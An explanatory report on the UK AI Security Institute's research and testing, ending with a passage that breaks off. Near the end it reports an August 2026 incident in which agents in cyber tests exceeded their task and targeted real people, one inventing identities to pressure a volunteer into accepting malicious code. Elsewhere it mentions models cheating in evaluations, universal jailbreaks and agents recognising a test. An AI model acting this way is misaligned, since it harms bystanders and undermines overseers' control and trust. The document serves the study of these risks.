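A developer may have little time to act on a test result. METR received the first checkpoint of GPT-5, a saved version of the unfinished model, on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so it would have had six days to fix any serious problem in those results or postpone the launch.

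METR wrote that it did the work for another evaluation "over only three weeks". In that time, testers can run existing tasks and look into some surprising results, but designing new tests for a particular model takes longer. SecureBio had eight days to assess two versions of GPT-5.5.

Government testers can also publish quickly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI published its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. The work itself may have taken longer. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and another model, Fable, before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

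The second step of the argument holds only for pre-deployment tests. AISI also tests models after launch, when the date matters less, and anyone can test a model that its developer has published for download. Research can have fixed deadlines too, such as when a report is due at an international summit. But missing a summit usually matters less than missing a launch, because by then the developer can no longer strengthen the model's safeguards before the public uses it.

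### Whether urgent tests push research aside

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the British institute would gain capacity by putting less emphasis on pre-release testing, and they warn it not to overstretch its technical staff. They write from outside the institute and give no figures for staff time. The institute lost early access to models for 17 days in autumn 2026, but that was too short a period to show whether research speeds up when this testing stops.

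On its recruitment page, AISI offers researchers the freedom to pursue "research bets without product pressure", but it also looks for people who track what influences decisions and drop work that doesn't. Such a person would probably put aside a three-year study to help with a test that a minister was waiting for, though the page is not evidence of how often this happens.

The American centre is a poor test of the argument because its difficulties have several causes. When the Associated Press described it in November 2026, the centre had lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In October, Reuters cited a report by the news website The Information that the government planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The centre is so small that such a move could slow both research and testing.

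Better methods can reduce the work testing requires. If a new statistical method narrowed the margin of error by a fifth, testers could reach the old precision with 36% fewer questions, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions (0.8² = 0.64). Specialists take a long time to write those questions, so the method could save more time than it took to develop. But the saving comes later, and staff have to postpone other work to develop the method.

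Software already does some of the routine work of testing. Several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, so they don't each have to build their own. But in the US centre's search for cheating, people still had to check the successful cases and close the loopholes. AISI called evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science" in an early account of its work, and a test automated this year may be too easy for next year's models.

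Outside evaluators can do some of the remaining work, as Scale AI did with the DualChem chemistry test. The essay on the OECD's website suggests that countries could also divide tests by subject or region. Both arrangements help small institutes more than large ones, but neither creates new specialists. If an evaluator hires a government's biologists to do work the government used to do, the shortage remains. Only people with government security clearance could run tests that use state secrets.

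### Whether an institute becomes a testing service

The British case is the best evidence against the argument's conclusion. On 26 October 2026 AISI published two biology studies, neither of which assessed a new product. One examined whether developers can make open protein models, which anyone can download, safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. The method worked and was selective, but further training could undo it. The other study examined whether restricting access to biological tools still protects anyone, by asking AI coding agents to rebuild published tools from limited information.

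Testing has also helped the AI Security Institute produce general knowledge. The institute compared the hacking abilities of open models with those of closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Measuring a trend like this requires comparable results for many models, and an institute that already has them can do it with little extra work.

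AISI's grants to outside researchers reserve money for research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme within the institute with a limit of £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. The institute's own staff still need time to choose the projects and follow their progress. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute against becoming a research funder because they want it to concentrate on work that only it can do.

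Its new money has no such protection. The Treasury describes the £120 million as an investment in the institute's "testing and research", and mentions testing new AI systems and developing technical standards as ways to build scientific understanding. Managers could spend nearly all of it on tests and still fit that description. The institute has continued to do research so far, but its budget is several times larger than the American institute's. Its example is therefore weak evidence of how much research a staff of a dozen could protect.

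### The risk of favouring research

An institute can also do too much research, duplicating work that universities would have done anyway while ministers wait for advice. In July 2025, a British MP asked how the remit of the AI Security Institute (AISI) differed from the Alan Turing Institute's. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025), the technology minister Feryal Clark replied that AISI studies the risks of advanced AI, their possible effects and ways to reduce them. But academics study all of these too, so the answer doesn't rule out duplication.

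The objection is stronger because taxpayers may pay more for the same study if AISI does it. AISI's lowest advertised salary is higher than the Turing Institute's top rate for a senior research associate. A university team could also have worked with the protein models in AISI's October study, because the models were open and required no special access. The case for doing the work inside government is better where researchers need unreleased models or secret information.

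Universities often lack the computing power for research on advanced AI, which is a reason for a government institute to do some of it. Governments can also solve this by giving academics access to computing power. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to put the National AI Research Resource, which provides such access, into law. Obernolte, who sponsored this bill too, feared that advanced research might otherwise happen only behind closed doors at large companies.

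The British government's reorganisation in July 2026 is likely to increase the demand for quick answers, because it will bring the institute closer to the people who need advice. The institute is moving to the centre of government, while UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, is to go to a new business and science department, according to Computer Weekly. This will also put the institute further from those who pay for long-term science.

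Some of that advice depends on research the institute has to do before anyone asks for it. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI could develop faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The institute could not have reached that view by testing one model before its launch, however thoroughly.

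## The United Kingdom: research and testing in one organisation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does its research and testing in one directorate of a ministry. Because the directorate is not a separate legal body, ministers can change its remit without passing a law. AISI describes its structure as unique within government and says it can "operate like a startup".

Its leaders have changed along with its name and host ministry. Adam Beaumont was the director in December 2025. By November 2026 it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and its vice-chair was Jade Leung, who had become chief technology officer in 2024.

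### How the institute chooses its work

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) lists three considerations for choosing research subjects. The risk should either be severe and widespread or threaten national security, the most advanced AI should make it significantly worse, and a government-backed organisation should be well placed to work on the solution. The institute asks other parts of government which risks are growing. Its partners include the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and the state's defence laboratory.

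AISI divides its staff by risk instead of by task, so it mostly avoids choosing how much effort to put into research and how much into testing. The cyber team, for example, works out how criminals might use AI in an attack, writes tests for the abilities they would need, runs the tests on new models and studies possible defences. The people who run a test therefore know what it was meant to measure and can turn an odd result into a research question. The drawback is that nothing stops the testing schedule from interrupting a researcher's work.

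The agenda is incomplete because the institute considers some of its methods and aims too sensitive to publish. It gives no details of the work on "dual-use science", meaning scientific abilities that could be used for good or harm. AISI had not announced a revised agenda on its blog by 26 October 2026, but it had become more open about this field, with two biology studies that month on open protein models and on rebuilding biological tools.

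### Research on risks

By May 2025 the cyber team had built more than 80 automated tests. It also used "expert probing", in which specialists in hacking and AI work with a model to find the limit of its abilities. The automated tests are quick enough to run before a launch, but the team found they often miss this limit.

The criminal misuse team studies whether models help people commit crimes. It worked with other government departments to write requests for technical help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting the auditors. Some requests were plainly harmful, while others could have had an innocent purpose. The team reworded and repeated the requests to make a large set, which it ran on various models. Another language model then sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals.

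A high share of substantial answers suggests that the developer has not trained the model well to refuse. It doesn't show how much the answers would help a criminal, who might find the same advice online. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that these tests used only text, measured only compliance and gave the model a single request. It planned to compare people using AI with people using internet search, which would measure the extra help directly. In early 2026 it published a method for assessing how models could assist in three more complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

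The autonomous systems team studies whether AI could cause serious harm without human direction. It borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works backwards through the failures that could lead to it. The team also breaks a dangerous ability into smaller ones and tests each separately. For example, it wrote 50 tasks covering the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The results can show which of these abilities a system still lacks, although success at one task does not prove that it could carry out the whole process.

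Two other teams need data about people more than new models. The societal resilience team, which began work in 2025, collects evidence on how people and organisations use AI. It looks for risks that no test of a single model would reveal, such as markets becoming unstable when many AI agents trade with one another. In 2026 the institute published an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use. The human influence team runs laboratory studies on persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots. In one study, a human or AI "detective" tries to work out another player's gender by questioning them, and that player is told either to be honest or to lie.

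### Research on solutions and on the tests themselves

The safeguards team uses software and manual methods to attack the measures that developers use to stop misuse. It tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The same attack can serve both purposes that the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives for such work: informing governments about risks and helping developers strengthen their systems.

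AgentHarm, which the institute presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, shows how research can become a routine test. It contains 110 malicious tasks for AI agents in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. The researchers found that leading models often complied without being tricked, and that simple tricks made them comply more without making them less competent. Most of the tasks are public, but the institute withheld some and uses the full set to test safeguards before a model's release. Developers can't train their models on the withheld tasks, so those tasks give a fairer result.

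The alignment team's work is the furthest from product testing. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and the team began with honesty because a dishonest system could hide other faults. It looks for "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a system will have some property if it is trained until more training would no longer change its behaviour. Real training may not reach that point, so the team also needs theory or experiments to show that it gets close enough. Other AISI researchers study how well people can oversee AI systems as those systems become more capable.

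The institute also has an evaluation science team, which checks the claims and statistical methods of AISI's other teams and of outside organisations. The team developed HiBayES, a statistical method that uses results from related tasks and models to improve an estimate when data are scarce. HiBayES belongs to the same family as the mixed models that NIST recommended in February 2026.

Another team works on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a task only because it has poor instructions or lacks a tool, and testers who don't fix these problems will underestimate the risk. The team develops better prompts, tools and agent designs, and adapts them to each new model during pre-deployment tests. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute had the best published result on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, and ranked third among general-purpose agents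 on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark.

### Which work needs unreleased models

| Subject | Main work in the agenda of May 2025 | Does the agenda mention work on unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Automated tests and expert probing | Yes |
| Criminal misuse | Tests of compliance with criminal requests | Yes |
| Autonomous systems | Tests of dangerous abilities on simulated websites and networks | Yes |
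| Safeguards | Attacks on refusals, filters and other protections | Yes |
| Elicitation | Methods for getting a model's best performance | Yes |
| Evaluation science | Statistical tools and checks on other teams' claims | No |
| Human influence | Laboratory studies and surveys | No |
| Societal resilience | Data on how people and organisations use AI | No |
| Alignment | Proofs, and experiments to check them | No |
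| Dual-use science | No details | No details |

The teams that work on unreleased models test released ones too, so they keep working when a developer withholds a model. The safeguards and elicitation teams also need special access because some of their experiments involve training a company's model further. The elicitation team has had privileged access to companies' services for such training.

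The evaluation scientists depend indirectly on early access to models, because they study results that other teams collect. The remaining teams could do much of their work with models already on the market, as universities do.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) listed 41 blog posts for 2026 up to 26 October. Only four were assessments of a single named model: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of the others presented general studies, tools or partnerships. The count is a poor measure of how staff spend their time, because AISI doesn't publish all its tests and a single test may take weeks.

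### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The tests had originally measured particular models separately, but together the results let the institute make general claims about how fast AI was changing.

AISI reported that by 2025 models succeeded at more than 40% of software tasks that would take a person an hour, up from fewer than 5% in late 2023. In 2023, models could complete cyber security tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require ten years or more. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, notes that models did consistently better on cyber tasks when they had better tools, but still struggled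 with realistic attacks that required success at several stages.

The report also covered tests of safeguards, in which AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's protections, for every system. But the time needed to find one rose from minutes to hours between two generations of models, which the institute estimated as a 40-fold improvement.

The ability charts track the best model so far, so their lines never fall. This suits a government that wants to know what the most capable system can do, but the charts don't show how the average model performs. The institute also chose systems it expected to match or surpass the best available. Outsiders can't fully repeat the work because some tests are secret.

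Some of the findings were soon out of date. By early May 2026 two models had completed every stage of one of AISI's simulated attacks. That month the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists informing policy and guiding talks with AI companies among the uses of the report's findings. A minister can use a trend to prepare for models that don't exist yet, while a test of one model is more useful to the developer deciding whether to release it.

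### The persuasion experiments

On 4 December 2025, *Science* published the AI Security Institute's largest study of persuasion. The institute and its academic partners wanted to know what makes a chatbot persuasive, which they could not learn by testing individual products.

The team ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 political issues and 19 language models, some of which the researchers had trained specifically to persuade. The team compared participants with a control group to separate the chatbot's effect from other changes in opinion.

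Tailoring arguments to each person and using larger models had fairly small effects on how persuasive AI was, though many people had feared both. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by as much as 27%. The most persuasive chatbots filled their answers with factual claims.

The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the chatbots made. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A developer who trained a chatbot only to persuade might therefore get one that misinforms people, even if the developer never asked it to lie.

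The study is fundamental research with a practical use. If training matters more than size, a government that monitors only the largest models could miss a small one trained for propaganda. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. Outside an experiment, many people would not start such a conversation or would leave it early. The results therefore measure how persuasive a chatbot can be when people pay attention, not its likely effect on an election.

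AISI needed money, computing power and tens of thousands of participants for these experiments, but not a secret model. A university department would have struggled to assemble those resources alone.

### Grants for alignment research

AISI also funds outside research. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced grants to a first group of 60 projects, and new partners brought the fund's total to £27 million, so the grants average at most £450,000 per project. In 2025, AISI gave 20 recipients up to £200,000 each under another programme, for research on AI's wider effects on society.

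AISI can't reassign a university mathematician to work on a model launch, and grants also support research in fields where the institute has few specialists. The agenda encourages outside research by breaking alignment into smaller problems that researchers can work on separately.

Grant holders don't automatically share the institute's access to unreleased models or secret information. This affects studies of how the newest models behave more than it affects proofs. The fund also isn't wholly independent of the industry, because OpenAI, whose models AISI tests, contributed about £5.6 million.

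### How Inspect works and who uses it

AISI released Inspect, its free evaluation software, in spring 2024 so that other people could use, check and extend the code. An evaluation in Inspect is called a task, and it has three main parts:

- The dataset contains the questions or assignments, usually with the correct answers or a description of a good answer.
- The solver determines how the model tackles each item. It may simply pass on the question, or it may let the model use tools over many steps.
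- The scorer marks the result by comparing it with the correct answer, running a program or asking another language model to grade it.

For a hacking puzzle, the dataset would hold the instructions and the secret string the model has to find. The solver would let the model run commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep those commands from affecting real systems. The scorer would check whether the model's answer contained the string. Inspect records every step, so a person can later see whether the model solved the puzzle or cheated.

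An evaluator can change one part and keep the others. They can run the same dataset and scorer on a second model to compare the two directly, or try a new solver on the first model to see whether better tools would improve its score. They can also repeat each item several times, as the Princeton researchers urged NIST to require.

The institute has added other free tools. Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests, and Inspect Scout helps people analyse transcripts. Optstop stops repeating a test item once the estimate is precise or stable enough, which saves computing power for items whose results are still uncertain.

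National institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, have adopted Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5, has also moved its evaluations to Inspect. In June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook describing the five layers of software behind its tests. AISI wrote that organisations could use the playbook as a model for "building their own AISI".

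Shared software makes it easier to repeat someone else's test, but two institutes can run the same badly written question in Inspect and get the same misleading result. A fault in the software could also affect many evaluators at once.

AISI also studies the sandboxes in which it tests models. In April 2026 it placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to prevent the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such clues could make a test less realistic, because a model that recognises that it is being tested might behave differently elsewhere. AISI tightened the security of its test environment after an incident in August 2026, when agents in a cyber test acted against real people and organisations.

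### What the change from "safety" to "security" altered

On 14 February 2025, the government announced the institute's new name and a stronger focus on crime and national security. It created the criminal misuse team with the Home Office and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The agenda that followed in May listed cyber misuse first among its risks and stressed the institute's work with security agencies. It also mentioned early work on combating AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

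The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. Three months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute still called itself the world's largest government team for "AI safety and security research". Its alignment researchers were working on systems far more capable than any that existed, a typical concern of AI safety, and the grants for alignment research came later. The institute also continued to study social questions. It started the societal resilience team in 2025, published a study of chatbots and voters that September, and in early 2026 examined how much AI helps people with common tasks at work. It still had no legal power over developers.

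### The dispute over its future

In March 2025 the institute's director thought mature standards for current AI were unlikely while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). The director also said that companies let the institute test unreleased models, though the law did not require it, because they wanted to learn about dangers in their own software.

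By autumn 2026 that arrangement looked less secure. The institute had just lost early access to new models for 17 days, and politicians were calling for regulation. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published that October in the parliamentary magazine *The House*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but described its path as delicate while demands for regulation grew.

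The institute had set out its own plan on 12 October. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that some risks now appear while a company is still developing a model. A test shortly before launch would come too late for these risks. The institute therefore wants to work with developers on better practices, which could later inform formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

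Under this plan, the institute would use three years of test results to see where companies' methods fail, and its research to suggest better ones. But a company that finds a practice too expensive could ignore it, and the companies with the weakest practices may have the least interest in joining.

On the same day, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports having experts inside the state, but it also shows the weakness of AISI, which has experts but, unlike the factory inspectorate, no such law to enforce.

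Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, took up that weakness in November. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee praises AISI's work but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, reports of incidents, or action by a company whose own assessment of a model's safety differs from the government's. It found ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of legal powers to see models and stop their release. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

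Legal powers would address the access problem, but they could change the institute's relationship with developers. A company might share less than the law required if it expected the testers to use the information against it. The government could reduce this risk by giving the powers to another body and keeping AISI as that body's technical adviser, though companies would still know that the results might reach a regulator.

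Cavanaugh and Camilleri would instead make the institute less dependent on early access by having it support the private firms that test and check AI systems. They say this industry provides 12,500 British jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Inspect could become the industry's standard software, which would lower costs for new firms. AISI could also help define the skills a firm needs to check AI for critical services such as power or water, and the national accreditation service could certify firms that qualify.

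Private firms could then take over some routine testing, leaving AISI more time to improve methods. But it would also have to spend time maintaining software for an industry and advising on government purchases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this goes beyond a research body's remit and would need a political decision.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to do more research on neglected international problems. One is verification, which would let countries or companies check whether others are keeping an agreement about AI. Another is how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. AISI would work on one or more of these problems with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious, high-risk research. They think AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither the United States nor China.

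Much of this research would not need unreleased models, so no foreign government could interrupt it by withholding them. However, early access to models is one of the main things that set AISI apart from a university. If AISI gave up too much pre-deployment testing, it would also have less recent experience to inform its advice on standards.

The government has so far asked the institute to do more in every area of its work. On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations. He told MPs the same day that independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's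 AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). These experts could follow a model from the start of its development, but AISI would have to take them from the same specialists who do its research and testing.

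## The British cyber tests followed step by step

AISI tests hacking more visibly than any other AI ability. All four assessments of a single named model that it listed on its blog between January and October 2026 were about hacking. The cyber team has also drawn general findings from its tests, and in July 2026 it had to halt some tests after AI agents acted against real people.

### Choosing a threat and building a test

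The team first decides which kind of attack to worry about, because this determines what the test must contain. Its early tests adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles like those in Cybench. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved on from these puzzles because they were unrealistic and too simple for advanced AI systems, and seldom included the monitoring that a real intruder would have to avoid. A puzzle usually tests one skill, but someone attacking a company has to find the valuable machines, obtain passwords and move from one computer to another, often over many hours.

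AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt a whole attack. Ghanem describes ranges that have several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software, and that are based on the institute's analysis of the risks from AI. One range, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company in 32 steps. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

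In both these ranges, the designers deliberately left a weak path for models to find. This guarantees that a solution exists, so a failure is evidence about the model. But it also makes the networks easier to attack than a well-run one.

### Getting the model's best performance

A model may fail only because the testers stopped it too early. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model can process in one attempt. In early 2026 the AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular found that recent models need a high cap to show their full hacking ability. A later study by the institute found that raising the cap changed the measured speed of progress as well as the scores. Two institutes that set different caps could therefore test the same models on the same tasks and disagree about how fast AI is improving.

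AISI also has permission to switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions. If a filter stopped an attack halfway, the testers wouldn't learn whether the model could have finished it. That is useful for a government to know because filters can fail. But the results apply to a version of the model that the public can't use, and AISI needs separate tests to find out how well the filters work.

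In some cyber tests, the institute gave models access to the open internet as well, since a human attacker would have it.

### Scoring and reporting

AISI scores models on a range such as The Last Ones by counting how many attempts reach the end and how many steps the model completes on average. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April 2026. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Human professionals need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

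The two scores give different impressions of the gap between these models. If Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps overall, its seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. The main difference was that Mythos Preview sometimes got past the obstacles that stopped both models at other times.

Evaluators also need to check scores against the record of what the model did, because AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In autumn 2026, AISI released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely.

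The last step is to report the results. Developers can use them to decide what protections a model needs, and the government can use them to warn organisations that might be attacked. The public often learns the results later. For example, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week, but AISI published its findings on 1 December.

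*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability at launch. AISI said its results supported that rating. A company has an interest in how its own model is rated, so an outside tester's agreement is useful even when it doesn't change the rating.

### How separate tests become a general finding

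When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two tests can be enough for a modest general claim like this, but a claim about the speed of progress needs many more results.

To make such a claim, evaluators usually estimate how long each task would take a skilled person. They then calculate the task length each model can complete at a chosen success rate, such as 50%, and compare models by release date. The AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that this length was doubling "every few months" for cyber tasks and that the newest models had exceeded its earlier trends.

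"Every few months" covers a wide range of forecasts. The length grows fourfold in a year if it doubles every six months, and 16-fold if it doubles every three.

The trend comes from what the institute calls a "narrow cyber suite", so it may not describe complete attacks on defended networks. The trend also depends on the token cap. If newer models make better use of large numbers of tokens, a low cap will understate their progress. Once a model can complete nearly all the longest tasks in a suite, evaluators know only that its limit is beyond those tasks. They have to write longer tasks, and time skilled people on them, before they can measure the trend again.

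AISI used a related comparison to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It found earlier closed models that performed about as well as the open ones and compared their release dates. The lag it reported in July 2026 was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

This matters to a government because people who download a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. The lag is a rough estimate of how long defenders have after the release of a closed model with a new ability before attackers can use a similar model without safeguards.

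The gap in ability between open and closed models can widen even as the lag between them shortens. Suppose the length of tasks that the best closed models could do doubled every eight months in 2025 and every four months in 2026. With an eight-month lag in 2025, open models could do tasks half as long. With a six-month lag in 2026, they could do tasks only about 35% as long.

The estimate is also limited to cyber tasks and based on only a few open models. Release dates can mislead too, because a company may finish a model long before releasing it. In the institute's joint test with the US centre in July, another open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models.

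### Zero Energy, the hardest range

By mid-2026 the older ranges were becoming too easy. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI needed a harder test to tell the next models apart.

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, reviewed the design. According to the institute's summary of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find and use a way into a company network that has no deliberately planted route.

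Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, security software on the computers and a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no other guidance.

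| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the models had succeeded the first time AISI tested them and that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

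The results also depend on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If the institute had capped each run at 50 million, at least half of the model's successes would probably have counted as failures.

The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A model has less need to do such research when a test contains a planted route, so the new design probably helped to reveal it.

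### How much the Zero Energy result proves

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not always succeed, even on this network. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. More importantly, all the runs took place on one network, and AISI would need more ranges to estimate how often the model could break into well-defended networks in general.

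Several features made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere:

- The developers' cyber safeguards were off.
- Nobody was watching for intruders. The security software worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or responded to them.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
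- A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended.

The lack of a response team may be the most important of these. If a model worked for 15 hours inside a real company, the staff would have that long to notice it. The configuration mistake does less damage to the comparison between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range.

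Zero Energy is also a small network with no real users or ageing systems, and it runs entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services. These differences could make a real network harder or easier to attack. For instance, an intruder might get into a real network through a forgotten old server, which Zero Energy doesn't have.

The institute may also have underestimated the models, because a larger budget, better software around the model or a human giving directions might improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It has so far published results only for OpenAI's models, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other companies' models.

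The NCSC responded to the results on the day they came out. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

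This advice is sensible even if the test exaggerates the danger, because the same measures protect against human attackers. But the test can't show how well the measures would work against the models, because AISI did not compare the range with a fully updated copy. That comparison would be a natural next experiment.

### The incident reported in August 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published the following month, explains that the institute had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. The comparison involved 122 runs across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of them, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people or organisations.

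The report counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a project volunteer to approve the change, but the volunteer refused. Agents also sent harmful files and messages to people, and one left public messages that helped later agents continue its work.

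AISI stopped all related tests within an hour of the alarm and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It found no evidence of harm outside the institute, though some actions had limited effects there. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

Going by the figures, Mythos 5 overstepped its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models didn't do so in any of their 44 runs. But these rates are a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere. Some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

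The institute's own choices contributed to the incident. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such a warning. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain what happened.

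AISI could not determine when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. That makes it harder to draw conclusions about the models from the incident, because an agent that deceives someone it believes to be real has a different fault from one that can't tell a real person from part of a test. The person affected faces the same danger in either case.

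In July the agents used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given them. They did not break out of their sandbox, an ability tested by SandboxEscapeBench, which the institute had published in March 2026. AISI had judged the risk of the connection acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

### The pause and the three changes

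AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it resumed them:

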